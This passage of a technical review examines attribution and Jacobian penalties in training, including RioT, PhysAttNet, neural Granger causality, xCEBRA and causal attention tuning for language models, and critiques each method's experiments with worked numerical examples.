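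These experiments test RioT under easier conditions than it would face in practice, because Kraus and colleagues chose the penalty weight using clean validation data. Such data can also be used to stop training before the network has fully learned the shortcut. On machine faults with the wave in one stretch, early stopping alone raised the convolutional network's score from 74% to 91%, nearly as high as RioT did. But it raised the larger classifier's score only from 53% to 67%, and on the energy forecasts with the copied future, its error was 0.81, compared with 0.52 for RioT. Clean validation data therefore explain some of the gain, but for most models the penalty adds a good deal more.

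The metal press is the most interesting case because nobody planted its spurious feature, the stroke speed. A force sensor recorded 2,264 strokes at speeds from 80 to 225 strokes per minute, some of them with a manipulated spring that made the parts tear. In the training data, all normal strokes were slow and all defective ones were fast. In the test data, the reverse was true. A network that relied only on speed would have been wrong on every test stroke, so the network that scored 66% after ordinary training had also learned something about defects.

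The attributions first pointed to two regions in the middle of the stroke, where friction depends on speed. Penalising attributions there raised accuracy to 78%, but the new attributions pointed to two further regions, where a plate lands on the metal and lifts off again. Marking all four regions, which make up about 27% of the series, raised accuracy to 82%.

That still leaves a gap of 13 points to the network trained on both kinds of stroke at the same speeds. The marked regions may also contain real signs of a defect, since two of them cover the start and end of the deep drawing that the faulty spring disrupts. Speed may also leave traces outside these regions. A fast stroke yields fewer sensor readings, and Kraus and colleagues interpolated every recording to 4,096 points, which may have smoothed fast and slow strokes differently along their whole length. Since the mask is the same for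 every stroke, a network trained with the four regions cut out would have been a useful control.

### Peaks as a target for attention

Saadallah, Tjus and colleagues (2026), in *PhysAttNet*, want no expert annotation at all. They forecast two kinds of signal: the forces on a milling tool, and the gamma-ray brightness of blazars, which are galaxies with a jet of matter pointing roughly at Earth. In both, the interesting events look like peaks. PhysAttNet is a small convolutional network that computes a feature vector for each of T′ time steps and forecasts from their average, weighted by softmax attention a. A peak detector runs over the input, and a bell-shaped Gaussian curve around each peak becomes the target attribution T. The alignment loss is

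(1/T′) Σₜ (aₜ − Tₜ)².

Suppose there are five time steps, with a peak at the third and a target of (0.05, 0.25, 0.40, 0.25, 0.05). If attention is spread evenly at 0.2, the squared deviations sum to 0.09, so the loss is 0.018. Moving every weight halfway to the target cuts the loss to a quarter. Two further terms are meant to keep the attention smooth and sparse. The smoothness term penalises jumps between neighbouring weights. The sparsity term is the average absolute weight, but softmax weights are positive and sum to one, so this term always equals 1/T′ and cannot influence training.

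The results, as root mean squared errors, are mixed. The weighted error counts the highest forces four times and the brightest months three times.

| Model | Milling | Milling, weighted | Blazars (10⁻⁸) | Blazars, weighted (10⁻⁸) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same network without attention | 0.772 | 0.833 | 8.65 | 9.83 |
| PhysAttNet | 0.758 | 0.765 | 8.19 | 9.79 |
| Transformer | 0.729 | 0.737 | 9.53 | 10.7 |

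PhysAttNet's weighted error on the milling data was 8% lower than the plain network's, but a transformer's was lower still. On the blazar data, PhysAttNet had the lowest error of the ten models tested. Its weighted error there was 0.4% lower than the plain network's, although Saadallah and colleagues see a particularly clear improvement on this measure.

That plain network is also the only ablation. It lacks the attention and all three extra terms, so the comparison can't separate the benefit of the Gaussian target from the benefit of having attention at all. A network with attention that wasn't trained toward that target would have separated the two. The plot of PhysAttNet's attention concentrating around flares doesn't separate them either, because the alignment loss trained it to do that.

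A detected peak is surely better described as a prior, the term Saadallah and colleagues use, than as a ground truth. The detector reads only the input and never compares it with the future that the network has to forecast. If a blazar's brightness in six months depended only on its brightness last month, the last step would be the only informative one, and a target centred on a flare fifteen months ago would be wrong. Even a Granger target, despite its faults, would avoid this error, because hiding the old flare would not make the forecast worse.

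The architecture's weighted average discards the order of the steps, so apart from effects at the edges of the window, the forecast can hardly depend on how long ago a flare happened. Saadallah and colleagues concede that sudden events, such as the onset of vibration in a milling tool, may not fit a smooth bump. For signals where dips matter, they suggest the target 1 − T, but this gives a flat stretch as much weight as a dip.

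### Early steps fade

Neither team tested its attribution loss on a recurrent network, which reads a series one step at a time and carries a memory forward. Such a loss may work poorly there, because the gradients for early inputs can vanish. In the LSTM, a common type of recurrent network, a forget gate between 0 and 1 sets how much of the old memory survives each step. *Input-Cell Attention Reduces Vanishing Saliency of Recurrent Neural Networks* (Ismail, Gunady and colleagues, 2019) showed that the gradient for an early input contains a factor for every later step, and that once the parts passing through the recurrent weights have died away, the forget gates control what is left. If the gate is 0.95 at every step, a gradient 50 steps back shrinks to 8% of its size. Squaring the gradient, as RioT's loss does, reduces that to 0.6%, so the loss would barely penalize a model for relying on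 a spurious feature near the start of the series.

A small gradient sometimes means that the model relies little on a time step, but not always. When Ismail and colleagues placed the only signal in the first 30 of 100 steps, the LSTM had an accuracy of 53%, so it had learned almost nothing from those steps and the small gradients there were accurate. But with the signal in steps 30 to 70, accuracy was 98.6% and the overlap between gradients and signal was still 0.000.

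Brain scans gave a similar result. People performed a task in the scanner and then rested, and networks were trained to identify the task from the scans. The rest period didn't help identify the task, since networks trained on it alone did no better than chance. But when inputs were ranked by the LSTM's gradients, more than 70% of the top tenth came from the final rest period.

The 2019 paper addresses fading by letting every LSTM step use all earlier inputs directly, which gives the gradient a short path to each of them. *Improving Deep Learning Interpretability by Saliency Guided Training* (Ismail, Feizi and Corrada Bravo, 2021) instead keeps the architecture unchanged, repeatedly masking the inputs with the smallest gradients and penalising any change in the output. This method needs no target attribution, and the paper reports less fading in recurrent networks, though each pass through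 the data took three times as long on an image task. Recurrent networks have other problems too. *Don't Get Me Wrong* (2022) compared attributions with labelled stretches of tool-tracking data and found that no attribution method worked reliably on a bidirectional LSTM.

### Which time or which feature?

In a multivariate time series, an attribution has to identify both the important time steps and the important features. Ismail, Gunady and colleagues (2020), in *Benchmarking Deep Learning Interpretability in Time Series Predictions*, tested this on 70 artificial datasets, most with 50 features over 50 time steps and a signal in a known block. They found that attribution methods often identified the right time step but gave high scores to nearly every feature in it. The problem occurred in recurrent, convolutional and transformer models. It largely disappeared when the same data was fed to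 the network as a single series or as an image, but the mechanism remained an open question.

Their fix scores time steps and features separately. It masks one whole time step and measures how much the attributions change, does the same for each feature at the important steps, and multiplies the two results. For plain gradients on a convolutional network, this raised the area under the precision–recall curve from 0.33 to 0.40 with a fixed block and from 0.23 to 0.34 with a moving one. The gain is modest for a lot of extra computation, which an attribution loss would have to repeat at every training step. RioT avoids the problem by handling only single series. PhysAttNet receives three force measurements but has one attention weight per time step, so its attention weights don't show which measurement mattered.

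Later work has partly answered the case against integrated gradients. Jang, Kim and Yang (2025), in *TIMING*, pointed out that the usual test removes all the top-ranked points at once. If one point raises the prediction by 0.3 and another lowers it by 0.3, removing both changes nothing, so a method that found two important points scores zero. Removing them one at a time and adding up the sizes of the changes gives 0.6. By this measure, with 50 points removed from hospital records, plain integrated gradients scored 0.34 on a recurrent network, against 0.20 for the best of the recent mask-learning methods. The averaging step in RioT's forecasting loss has the same weakness as the usual test.

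Jang and colleagues also object to the path used in integrated gradients. Scaling a whole series down to zero preserves its shape and passes through inputs unlike any in the training data. Their version keeps random segments at their original values along the path, which raised the score from 0.34 to 0.37.

*Towards A Unified Information Bottleneck Framework for Time Series Explanations* (2026), however, shows that integrated gradients marks needlessly large areas around a planted signal. In *GRAIL*, Menadjiev, Shen and colleagues (2026) argue that a single time step is the wrong unit for attribution, because meaning lies in stretches such as one phase of a heartbeat. They also argue that the choice of baseline often dominates the result. Experts usually mark stretches anyway, but RioT squares the attribution of each step separately, so noise at single steps enters the loss.

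### Planting the answer

Real time series rarely come with labels for the important time steps, so researchers generate synthetic series in which those steps are known. *xaitimesynth* (Baer, 2026) implements the usual method in software. Each series is the sum x = n + f, where n is a background such as random noise and f is a class-specific pattern that is zero outside a window. The software records this window as a mask marking the important time steps.

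Suppose a series has ten time steps, with a pulse at steps 4, 5 and 6, and a network's attributions are

(0, 0, 0, 0.8, 0.9, 0.3, 0.5, 0, 0, 0).

*Relevance mass accuracy* is the share of the total attribution that falls inside the window, which here is 2.0 out of 2.5, or 80%. *Relevance rank accuracy* is the share of the top-ranked steps that fall inside the window, counting as many steps as the window contains. The top three here are steps 5, 4 and 7, and two of them are inside, which gives 67%. A third score, the area under the precision–recall curve, covers every possible cutoff. Random attributions would score about 0.3 on it here because the window covers 30% of the series. *Why Do Class-Dependent Evaluation Effects Occur with Time Series Feature Attributions?* (Baer, Grau and colleagues, 2025) rescales this score so that chance is 0 and a perfect ranking is 1.

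All of this assumes that the network uses the planted pattern. Baer considers that likely if the network is accurate and only the pattern distinguishes the classes, but warns that the recipe can accidentally introduce other differences, for example by standardising each series separately. One of the 2025 datasets adds a constant 2 to unit-variance noise for 30 of 150 steps in one class and for 60 steps in the other. After standardising, the unshifted steps average about −0.31 in the first class and −0.57 in the second. A network could then largely tell the classes apart from these steps, which lie outside the mask, and a perfectly accurate attribution would score lower for showing this. This may explain why attributions for the class with the longer shift were close to random on this dataset.

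Newer benchmarks take some precautions. *AnchorMoE* (2026) hides 16-step patterns in 128-step series, adds competing patterns, and scores attributions only where the network classified the series correctly. For forecasting, *Information Bottleneck Learning for Faithful Time Series Forecasting Explanations* (2026) generates the future from known parts of the input and adds a repeating cycle that is excluded from the mask. PhysAttNet would be an obvious candidate for such a test, using series in which a planted dip determines the future and a tall peak has no effect on it.

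An attribution method can score well at finding planted time points and still be poor at identifying what the network relies on. On one artificial dataset, Jang and colleagues found that a mask-learning method called ContraLSP recovered the planted points much better than integrated gradients, with a recall score of 0.85 against 0.43. But removing the points that integrated gradients ranked highest changed the network's output by 0.196, compared with 0.158 for ContraLSP. Baer and colleagues compared these two kinds of test on eight artificial datasets and found only weak correlations between them. Often, the class whose attributions scored better on one test scored worse on the other.

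## Jacobian penalties that recover a causal graph without being shown it

Every method described so far needs a target from auxiliary predictors, an expert, a discovery algorithm or marks on an image. A penalty can also work without a target by pushing all of a forecaster's derivatives towards zero, so that only those that improve the forecast stay large. Researchers read the large derivatives as causal links and use the true graph only to score these links. If the scores are good, a target may be unnecessary.

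### One forecaster for every series

Most earlier neural networks for finding Granger causes forecast one series each. A penalty on the first layer's weights removed useless inputs, because a series whose weights all reach zero cannot affect that network's forecast. This fails for a network that forecasts every series at once. Rainfall may help forecast a river's level but not air pressure, yet both forecasts use the same first-layer weights for rainfall, so setting those weights to zero would remove rainfall from both.

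Zhou, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Jacobian Regularizer-based Neural Granger Causality*, penalise the Jacobian instead, which has a separate entry for every pair of series and every lag. With D series and the last τ time steps as input, J has D rows and Dτ columns, and the training loss is

L = mean squared error + λ‖J‖.

The penalty term had two versions, the sum of the absolute values of the Jacobian's entries and the sum of their squares. After training, the derivative of series j's forecast with respect to series i's value α steps earlier gives the strength of the link from i to j at lag α.

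*Interpretable Models for Granger Causality Using Self-Explaining Neural Networks* (Marcinkevičs and Vogt, 2021) took an earlier approach, penalising coefficients instead of derivatives. Its model forecasts each series as a weighted sum of past values, with coefficients that small networks recompute at every time step. Penalising these coefficients leaves the same loophole as in the attentive mixture of experts, because a series can influence the forecast through the coefficients of other series. If the forecast is x₁x₂, the model can use x₁ as the coefficient of x₂ and give x₁ itself a coefficient of zero. The Jacobian closes this loophole, because the derivative of the forecast with respect to x₁ is x₂.

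With a hundred series, penalizing the full Jacobian takes a lot of computation, but a penalty on the sum of its squared entries can be estimated from a single gradient. This is the gradient, with respect to the inputs, of the dot product between the outputs and a random unit vector. On average, its squared length is proportional to the sum of the squared entries. With batches of 100 examples, one random vector per training step gives practically the same model as the exact calculation.

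### Two series before and after the penalty

Let A be pure noise and let B follow it with a delay:

Aₜ = noise,  Bₜ = 0.6Aₜ₋₁ + 0.3Bₜ₋₁ + noise,

with the noise scaled so that both series have variance 1. A and B at the same moment are then uncorrelated, which makes the effect of the penalty easy to calculate. Suppose a linear forecaster trained on a short record has picked up some chance correlations. The last two columns show its Jacobian after training with λ = 0.2, if the loss adds up the squared errors of both series.

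| Link | Truth | No penalty | Absolute values | Squares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A → A | 0 | 0.06 | 0 | 0.05 |
| B → A | 0 | −0.09 | 0 | −0.075 |
| A → B | 0.6 | 0.66 | 0.56 | 0.55 |
| B → B | 0.3 | 0.24 | 0.14 | 0.20 |

The penalty on absolute values moves every entry towards zero by λ/2, stopping at zero, so both false links disappear. It also removes much of the weak but real link from B to itself, and a λ of 0.48 would delete that link altogether. The penalty on squares divides every entry by 1 + λ, so no entry reaches zero and their order by size stays the same.

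The area under the precision–recall curve depends only on that order, so the squared penalty would not improve it in this example. The penalty helps when the data don't determine the derivatives. In the largest linear test of Zhou and colleagues, each forecast had 1,000 inputs (100 series at ten lags) and the records had at most 600 time steps, so many forecasters fit the data perfectly. The penalty favours those with small derivatives.

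When the true graph is unknown, users also need a cutoff to separate real links from noise. Zhou and colleagues pair stretches of the series from different times, which destroys the links between them, and train the same network on 50 such datasets. They set the cutoff two standard deviations above the average derivative from these runs. Marcinkevičs and Vogt train a second model on the time-reversed series, where the arrows should reverse, and choose the cutoff at which the two graphs agree best.

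### Scores against known graphs

This table shows the area under the precision–recall curve for networks with zero and five extra hidden layers. The brain scans are simulated recordings of 15 regions. Lorenz-96 is a toy model of the atmosphere, here with ten variables that influence one another nonlinearly.

| Data | Extra layers | No penalty | Squared penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, 100 series | 0 | 0.67 | 0.95 |
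| Linear, 100 series | 5 | 0.61 | 0.69 |
| Brain scans | 0 | 0.27 | 0.75 |
| Brain scans | 5 | 0.23 | 0.33 |
| Lorenz-96 | 0 | 0.57 | 0.69 |
| Lorenz-96 | 5 | 0.96 | 0.99 |

The penalty raised the score in every row, but the depth of the network mattered about as much. On Lorenz-96, a deep network without the penalty scored far higher than a shallow one with it. For each dataset, Zhou and colleagues used the score from the better depth when comparing with other methods. With real data, someone would have to choose the depth without knowing the graph, perhaps by forecast error, but the network that forecasts best may not recover the graph best.

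Results range from perfect to poor across datasets. On the 100 linear series, the version with absolute values scored 1.000, as did an older method that uses the Jacobian only after training. On Lorenz-96, the two versions scored 0.994 and 0.989, and the best competing method scored 0.968. On simulated gene networks, where only 1% to 6% of the possible links exist, the squared version scored between 0.13 and 0.20. These scores are well above chance, but most of the links that a biologist followed up would be false.

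The penalty also improved the forecasts on Lorenz-96, lowering the test error from 0.109 to 0.083 while raising the training error from 0.005 to 0.020. The record had only 500 time steps, so the network without the penalty had probably memorised part of it.

If a graph is available, the penalty can be more selective. *Discrete-time reduced-order modeling of multiscale turbulent systems* (2026) penalises only the derivatives that an estimated causal graph marks as absent, and caps each at a maximum γ:

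min((∂f_k/∂x_j)², γ).

If the estimated graph wrongly omits a real link, the prediction loss can push the link's derivative past √γ, where the penalty stops growing. Because the penalty is capped, it also fails to push a false link's derivative towards zero if that derivative is already above √γ.

### From recorded neurons back to what they encode

A forecaster's inputs are candidate causes, but in neuroscience the inputs are often effects. For example, a rat's position influences when certain neurons fire, and researchers want to know which recorded neurons carry information about position. *Time-series attribution maps with regularized contrastive learning* (Schneider, González Laiz et al., 2025) introduces a method for this called xCEBRA. Let z be the underlying factors, such as position and speed, and x = g(z) the recorded activity. The ground truth is the Jacobian of g, which is zero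 wherever a factor does not affect a neuron. Researchers cannot observe g, but they can train a network f, called an *encoder*, to map x back to z.

*Contrastive learning* trains the encoder to map moments that belong together to nearby points and random pairs of moments to distant ones. Two moments belong together if they are adjacent in time, or if a recorded variable such as position differs between them by a typical one-step change. xCEBRA uses the recorded variable for some of the encoder's outputs and time alone for others, so that the latter can capture factors that nobody measured. It also adds a penalty to the contrastive loss, equal to λ times the sum of the squared entries of the encoder's Jacobian. Schneider and colleagues first train with λ = 0, then raise λ as far as they can without increasing the contrastive loss.

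The encoder's gradients alone can give wrong attributions. Suppose one neuron's activity is x₁ = z₁ and another's is x₂ = z₁ + z₂. The encoder must compute z₂ = x₂ − x₁, so z₂ has a gradient of −1 with respect to the first neuron, even though z₂ does not affect that neuron. Inverting the encoder's Jacobian corrects this. The Jacobian's rows are (1, 0) and (−1, 1), and its inverse has one row per neuron, (1, 0) and (1, 1). The zero in the inverse's first row is correct because the first neuron depends on z₁ but not z₂. Schneider and colleagues call this attribution the *inverted neuron gradient*.

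The penalty is needed because there are usually more neurons than factors. If x₁ = z and x₂ = z, the encoder can return ax₁ + (1 − a)x₂ for any a. At a = 1 the gradient is (1, 0). Its pseudo-inverse, which extends the inverse to non-square tables, is also (1, 0), so the second neuron looks unrelated to z. The penalty is the sum of squares a² + (1 − a)², which is smallest at a = ½. There the pseudo-inverse is (1, 1), the correct answer for both neurons. This method therefore gives both duplicates full credit, whereas a Granger target gives them no importance. A penalty on absolute values would not favor a = ½, because |a| + |1 − a| is the same for every a from 0 to 1.

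### What the theorem guarantees

Schneider and colleagues prove that the inverted neuron gradient is zero in the same places as the Jacobian of g, even if g is nonlinear. The theorem does not cover the sizes of the nonzero entries, because the encoder recovers each factor only up to a linear transformation, which can stretch or rotate it. For the same reason, the guarantee about zeros holds for whole factors, not for single coordinates within them. For example, if a neuron responds only to how far east the rat is, a rotated encoder would spread that response over both coordinates of position.

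The assumptions are demanding:

- The data are unlimited, and training reaches the exact minimum of the loss.
- The recordings contain no noise, and no two states of the factors produce the same activity.
- Each factor changes independently of the others, in steps whose distribution fits the similarity measure used in training.

Real neurons are noisy, and a rat's next position depends on its speed and direction, so the method's main application violates at least two of these assumptions. A second theorem is more immediately useful. If a recorded variable is unrelated to the neural activity, the contrastive loss cannot fall below its chance level, so a loss that stays there is a sign that researchers should not interpret the attributions.

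The main test used ten artificial datasets with 50 simulated neurons and factors with four to nine dimensions in total. The score is the probability that a real link ranks above an absent one, so 50% is chance. Plain gradients without the penalty scored 79.2%. Adding only the penalty raised this to 88.0%, adding only the inversion to 87.9%, and adding both to 98.2%. For factors without a recorded variable, the full method scored 99.2%, compared with 84.2% without the penalty. The penalty also helped without contrastive learning, raising the score of an ordinary supervised network's gradients from 79.2% to 93.0%.

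On 400 simulated cells of a rat exploring a box, xCEBRA scored 99.9%, but several simpler combinations reached 100%, so this test can't rank them. The results do support the penalty, which raised the score of the supervised network's gradients from 63.7% to 100%. For real recordings of grid cells, which fire at regularly spaced positions, Schneider and colleagues plot each cell's attribution to position against a standard measure of how grid-like its firing is. The plot separates the grid cells from shuffled controls, but this is easy because shuffling destroys any relation to position. A recording with several known cell types would be a harder test.

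### What an ordinary forecaster already contains

The deep network's score of 0.96 on Lorenz-96 without a penalty suggests that good forecasting may be enough to recover the graph. Zhang, Panum and colleagues (2020) had already relied on this in *CAUSE* for sequences of events such as diagnoses and prescriptions. They train a network to predict the next events, then add up attributions such as integrated gradients for each pair of event types. Wang, Wang and Huang (2026) argue the point more generally in *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner*. They train a transformer, the architecture behind large language models, to forecast all the series, and by default they add no penalty on its derivatives.

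Their theorem concerns the probability distribution p of the next value given the past. Series j at some lag is a direct cause if and only if

E[(∂ log p / ∂xⱼ)²] > 0,

where xⱼ is its value at that lag. If the noise is Gaussian with constant variance, this is the average squared gradient of the best forecast, divided by the noise variance. The theorem requires that all effects take at least one time step, that the input window is long enough to contain every cause, and that no two effects cancel exactly. Hidden variables must not make the outcome depend on anything other than its recorded causes once those are known.

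The theorem applies to any model that fits the distribution well enough, not just transformers, and Wang and colleagues found that a simple convolutional network often performed about as well. Their training departs from the theorem by using a squared-error loss, which trains a network to predict only the average outcome. A cause that changes how much the outcome varies, but not its average, therefore satisfies the theorem's inequality but has a gradient of zero.

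The barometer example from the first section violates the condition on hidden variables, so an ordinary forecaster would show a strong link from barometer to wind. A Jacobian penalty would shrink all the links without singling this one out for removal. *Geometry-aware neural causal discovery for large-scale spatiotemporal systems* (2026), which also reads a graph from the Jacobian of a trained forecaster, warns that such a graph does not establish what an intervention would do.

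### Where the transformer's graphs go wrong

Wang and colleagues extract a graph by computing a variant of gradient times input, averaging its absolute value over time, and keeping the three highest-scoring inputs for each series. The table compares the F1 scores of these graphs with those of PCMCI, an established method that repeatedly tests for independence.

| Data | Transformer | PCMCI |
|---|---|---|
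| Linear, 10 series | 0.95 | 0.69 |
| Monotonic functions | 0.40 | 0.36 |
| Monotonic and piecewise linear functions | 0.73 | 0.40 |
| Random networks, noise added | 0.64 | 0.59 |
| Random networks, noise as an input | 0.58 | 0.62 |
| Nonlinear, 100 series | 0.58 | 0.15 |

The transformer missed many real links on nonlinear data, and found only 42% of them when the functions were monotonic. It beat PCMCI in most rows, but PCMCI used a test for linear relationships, which put it at a disadvantage in every row but the first. A method designed for linear systems scored 0.98 on the linear data.

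Three is also the average number of causes per series that Wang and colleagues set in their simulator. The extraction rule therefore uses a fact about the true graph, which distorts one of their conclusions. With ten hidden variables, the F1 score fell from 0.95 to 0.60, which they take as a sign that the transformer learns spurious links. But the rule always draws 30 links for ten series. Their error counts imply that the recorded series had about 27 real links between them when nothing was hidden, and only about 13 when ten variables were. The transformer found all the real links in both cases and the rest of the 30 had to be false, so the highest possible F1 with ten hidden variables was about 0.6. The barometer example shows that hidden causes can mislead a forecaster, but this experiment can't show how often they do.

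The need for data is a clearer limitation. The simulated records had between 50,000 and a million time steps, around a hundred to two thousand times as many as those of Zhou and colleagues. For a benchmark with realistic air quality, traffic and medical data, Wang and colleagues cut the transformer down to a single layer and added a sparsity constraint on its gradients after all. They report the probability that a real link outranks an absent one:

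| Method | Air quality | Traffic | Medical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer with gradient constraint | 0.87 | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| Two-layer network, same extraction | 0.91 | 0.63 | 0.87 |
| Zhou and colleagues, squared penalty | 0.93 | 0.73 | 0.75 |

The method designed around a Jacobian penalty beat the transformer on all three datasets. So the penalty seems to make up for a lack of data. It helps a good deal when the record is short, but a forecaster with a long enough record can do without it, at least if the relationships are simple.

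### A causes B causes C

*The Failures of Marginal Influence-Based Attribution Methods for Global Time Series Explanations* (2026) raises a separate objection, that a flat list with one score per input cannot faithfully describe a chain of causes. The paper is not entirely consistent about why. According to its abstract, the main fault is in how existing methods compute the scores, not in the use of single numbers. A later section describes the failure as representational, because a single number cannot record which other variables a dependency is conditioned on.

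A small chain separates the two complaints. Let A be noise with variance 1, and

Bₜ = Aₜ₋₁ + noise,  Cₜ = Bₜ₋₁ + noise.

A perfect forecaster of the next C has a derivative of 1 with respect to the latest B and 0 with respect to every past A. This correctly lists the direct causes of C but omits A's indirect effect. The full Jacobian also has a row for the forecast of B, with a derivative of 1 with respect to A, and the two rows together give the whole chain. Multiplying the derivatives along the chain gives the total effect of A on C, which is 1 after two steps. One list per output is therefore enough to recover the chain. The paper proposes a table of scores indexed by source, target and lag, which has the same shape as the Jacobian of Zhou and colleagues.

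The list also depends on the forecasting horizon. A forecaster that predicts C two steps ahead has a derivative of 1 with respect to the latest A and 0 with respect to the latest B, because the B that will affect that C has not happened yet. Someone who saw only this list would conclude that B is irrelevant.

The complaint about computation holds for some methods but not others. In the paper's experiment with a noisy chain, a model used only the middle variable. Four gradient-based methods correctly gave the first variable a score of 0, while ShapTime, a version of Shapley values for time series, gave it 1.27. The gradient-based methods failed when the middle variable was an exact multiple of the first. In that case, two models can make identical predictions on all possible data but have different gradients. The first variable's score was 0 for one model and 0.25 for the other.

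The chain shows what Jacobian penalties would do, though the paper does not test them. Suppose the noise in B has variance 0.25, the data are unlimited and λ = 0.25. Ordinary training gives the forecast of C a derivative of 0 with respect to A two steps back and 1 with respect to B one step back. Penalising absolute values gives 0 and 0.9, which is still the right graph. Penalising squares gives 0.29 and 0.64, because two moderate derivatives on correlated inputs incur a smaller penalty than one large derivative. This adds a direct link from A to C that is in neither the data nor the unpenalised forecaster. It may partly explain why the squared penalty scored 0.95 on the 100 linear series and the absolute-value penalty scored 1.000.

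If B copies A exactly, A's value two steps back equals B's value one step back, so the squared penalty splits the derivative equally between them. An equal split was right for the two identical neurons, which were both effects of z, but here only B directly causes C. The penalty on absolute values is the same for all the possible splits, and no amount of data from the same system would reveal the right one.

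## Language models: attention trained on causal tokens

Someone who understands a subject can often tell a cause from its copy when the data alone don't distinguish them. This is easiest with text. If asked why a word problem has the answer 43, most people will point to the two numbers that add up to it. In *CAT* (Causal Attention Tuning), Han, Zhao and colleagues (2025) turned such judgments into a target for the attention of large language models, which write text one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time.

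### From handwritten examples to a matrix

Because marking thousands of problems by hand would cost too much, Han and colleagues had another language model, ChatGLM-4-air, label them. They wrote a prompt for each dataset that described the task and included a handwritten example. Given a training question and its answer, the model lists the important phrases and the earlier phrases that each depends on. In one handwritten example, William has 2 bottle caps and buys 41 more, so the answer, 43.0, depends on "2 bottle caps" and "41 more". The labels cost roughly 15 US cents per million tokens of training text.

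A program then splits the phrases into tokens and fills in an adjacency matrix with one row and one column per token. A 1 in row i and column j means token i depends on the earlier token j, and every other entry is 0. If an answer has two tokens and its causes have five, the program enters ten ones. A language model predicts each token from the position just before it, so the attention used to predict token i + 1 is in row i of the attention map. Han and colleagues therefore shift the matrix up by one row.

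A language model also has many attention maps, because each layer contains several attention units, called heads. It is hard to know which heads matter for a given task, so CAT averages the maps across all heads and layers.

### The loss for one row

In each row with labelled causes, let Cᵢ be the average attention on the causal tokens and Nᵢ the average on the remaining ones. The attribution loss is

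Σᵢ max(0, α − Cᵢ/Nᵢ),

so a row adds nothing once its causal tokens get at least α times the average attention of the rest. The penalty weight shrinks by a factor of e ≈ 2.7 with every pass through the data, which means that the loss acts mostly early in training.

Suppose a model is about to predict someone's cancer risk, and the row covers four tokens:

| | Start of text | Smoking | Yellow fingers | Weight |
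|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.60 | 0.08 | 0.20 | 0.12 |
| Causal? | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

C is (0.08 + 0.12)/2 = 0.10 and N is (0.60 + 0.20)/2 = 0.40, so the ratio is 0.25. With α = 0.3, the loss is 0.05. Moving 0.04 of attention to the two causes raises the ratio to 0.32 and removes the loss. But the loss does not distinguish misleading tokens from harmless ones, so all of that 0.04 can come from the start of the text, leaving yellow fingers with 0.20, more than either cause. The loss also constrains only averages, so a few heads can satisfy it while the others keep attending to yellow fingers.

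Han and colleagues mostly used α values from 0.05 to 0.35. These seem low, since an α of 0.3 lets causal tokens get less than a third of the average attention of the others. The reason is probably that language models tend to put a large share of their attention on the first few tokens whatever these mean, a phenomenon known as the *attention sink*. If the first token in a row of 100 gets 80% of the attention and the other 99, including five causal tokens, share the rest equally, the ratio of average causal to average non-causal attention is 0.19. An α of 0.2 would therefore already require the causal tokens to get slightly more attention on average than the other ordinary tokens.

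### Smoking, yellow fingers and cancer risk

The main test is an artificial dataset called the Spurious Token Game. Each example lists eight attributes of a person with values from 1 to 10, and the person's cancer risk is high if

1.2 · smoking + 0.7 · weight − exercise ≥ 7.2.

Room size and "certain gene" are irrelevant, and three other attributes are spurious. In the training data, the value for yellow fingers is always 1.5 times the value for smoking, clothing size equals weight, and hormones are half of exercise, all rounded down. One test set keeps these proportions, and another draws every attribute independently, which creates a distribution shift. A harder version has 14 variables and an answer between 0 and 100.

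Han and colleagues trained TinyLlama-1.1B, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Llama-3.1-8B. They either updated all the weights (for the two smaller models) or used LoRA, which keeps the original weights fixed and trains small additions to them. The table gives some of the accuracies in percent, with ordinary training first and CAT second.

| Model and training data | Same distribution | Shifted |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, LoRA, 400 examples | 90.5 → 94.0 | 86.25 → 89.0 |
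| Llama, LoRA, 800 examples | 93.25 → 93.5 | 64.5 → 90.5 |
| Llama, LoRA, 1,600 examples | 96.0 → 96.75 | 88.25 → 89.25 |
| Qwen, all weights, 400 examples | 55.0 → 74.0 | 53.5 → 62.5 |
| Qwen, LoRA, 800 examples | 93.25 → 90.5 | 82.0 → 88.0 |
| Qwen, all weights, hard version | 56.6 → 62.5 | 25.4 → 55.9 |

Under distribution shift, CAT equalled or beat ordinary training in all 20 comparisons, by an average of 7.6 points. Two gains, of 26 and 30.5 points, account for more than a third of the total improvement, and the other 18 comparisons average 5.3 points. The 26-point gain needs some caution because it coincides with a dip in Llama's score under ordinary training, which was 86.25% with 400 examples, 64.5% with 800 and 88.25% with 1,600. Han and colleagues take the dip as evidence that more data can strengthen a spurious correlation, but they used a single random seed, so one unlucky run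 could also explain it. At the other two sizes, CAT gained 2.75 points and 1 point, where one point is four of the 400 test cases.

The choice of α may also have favored CAT. Han and colleagues searched over a grid of values on the easier version, for which they list training and test sets but no validation set. If they used the test scores to choose α, CAT had several attempts at each test, compared with one for ordinary training. They also put chance at 50%, but the formula makes only about a third of people high-risk, so unless they balanced the classes, answering "low" every time would score 66%. TinyLlama with CAT scored within three points of 66% in four of its six shifted tests on the easier version.

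Qwen's rise from 55% to 74% on the *same* distribution is harder to explain by spurious features, because yellow fingers predict the risk almost as well as smoking there. More likely, the model learned from the labels which three of the eight attributes were sufficient, which it had not learned from the 400 examples alone. In the table, CAT reduced accuracy on the same distribution only once, when Qwen was trained with LoRA on 800 examples. Accuracy fell by 2.75 points there but rose by 6 under the shift, as one would expect if the model had stopped using a helpful proxy.

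### Arithmetic and ablations

The average gain on ordinary school mathematics and science questions was 1.56 points, with drops in 3 of 35 comparisons. The largest drop was 1.94 points, for Qwen trained with LoRA on one set of arithmetic problems and tested on another. The largest gain was TinyLlama's rise from 14% to 21% on four-option multiple-choice science questions, which means little because guessing would give about 25%.

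For one arithmetic dataset, MAWPS, Han and colleagues report averages over six values of α, so the results don't benefit from picking the best value. These averages are about 3 points higher than with ordinary training when all the weights are trained, but at most half a point higher with LoRA. The gain from CAT may therefore depend on how freely training can change the attention.

The other ablations had small effects. Keeping the penalty weight constant instead of shrinking it lowered scores by 0.4 points on average. Raising α improved accuracy at first and then reduced it, and Han and colleagues attribute the drop to a conflict with the attention patterns from pretraining. Replacing ChatGLM-4-air with GPT-4o, at over a hundred times the cost, raised three of the five MAWPS averages and lowered two. Either ChatGLM-4-air's labels were already good, or label quality matters little. Training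 on shuffled labels would have distinguished between these explanations. If a matrix with its ones in random places helped just as much, the causal content of the labels could not be the reason for the gain.

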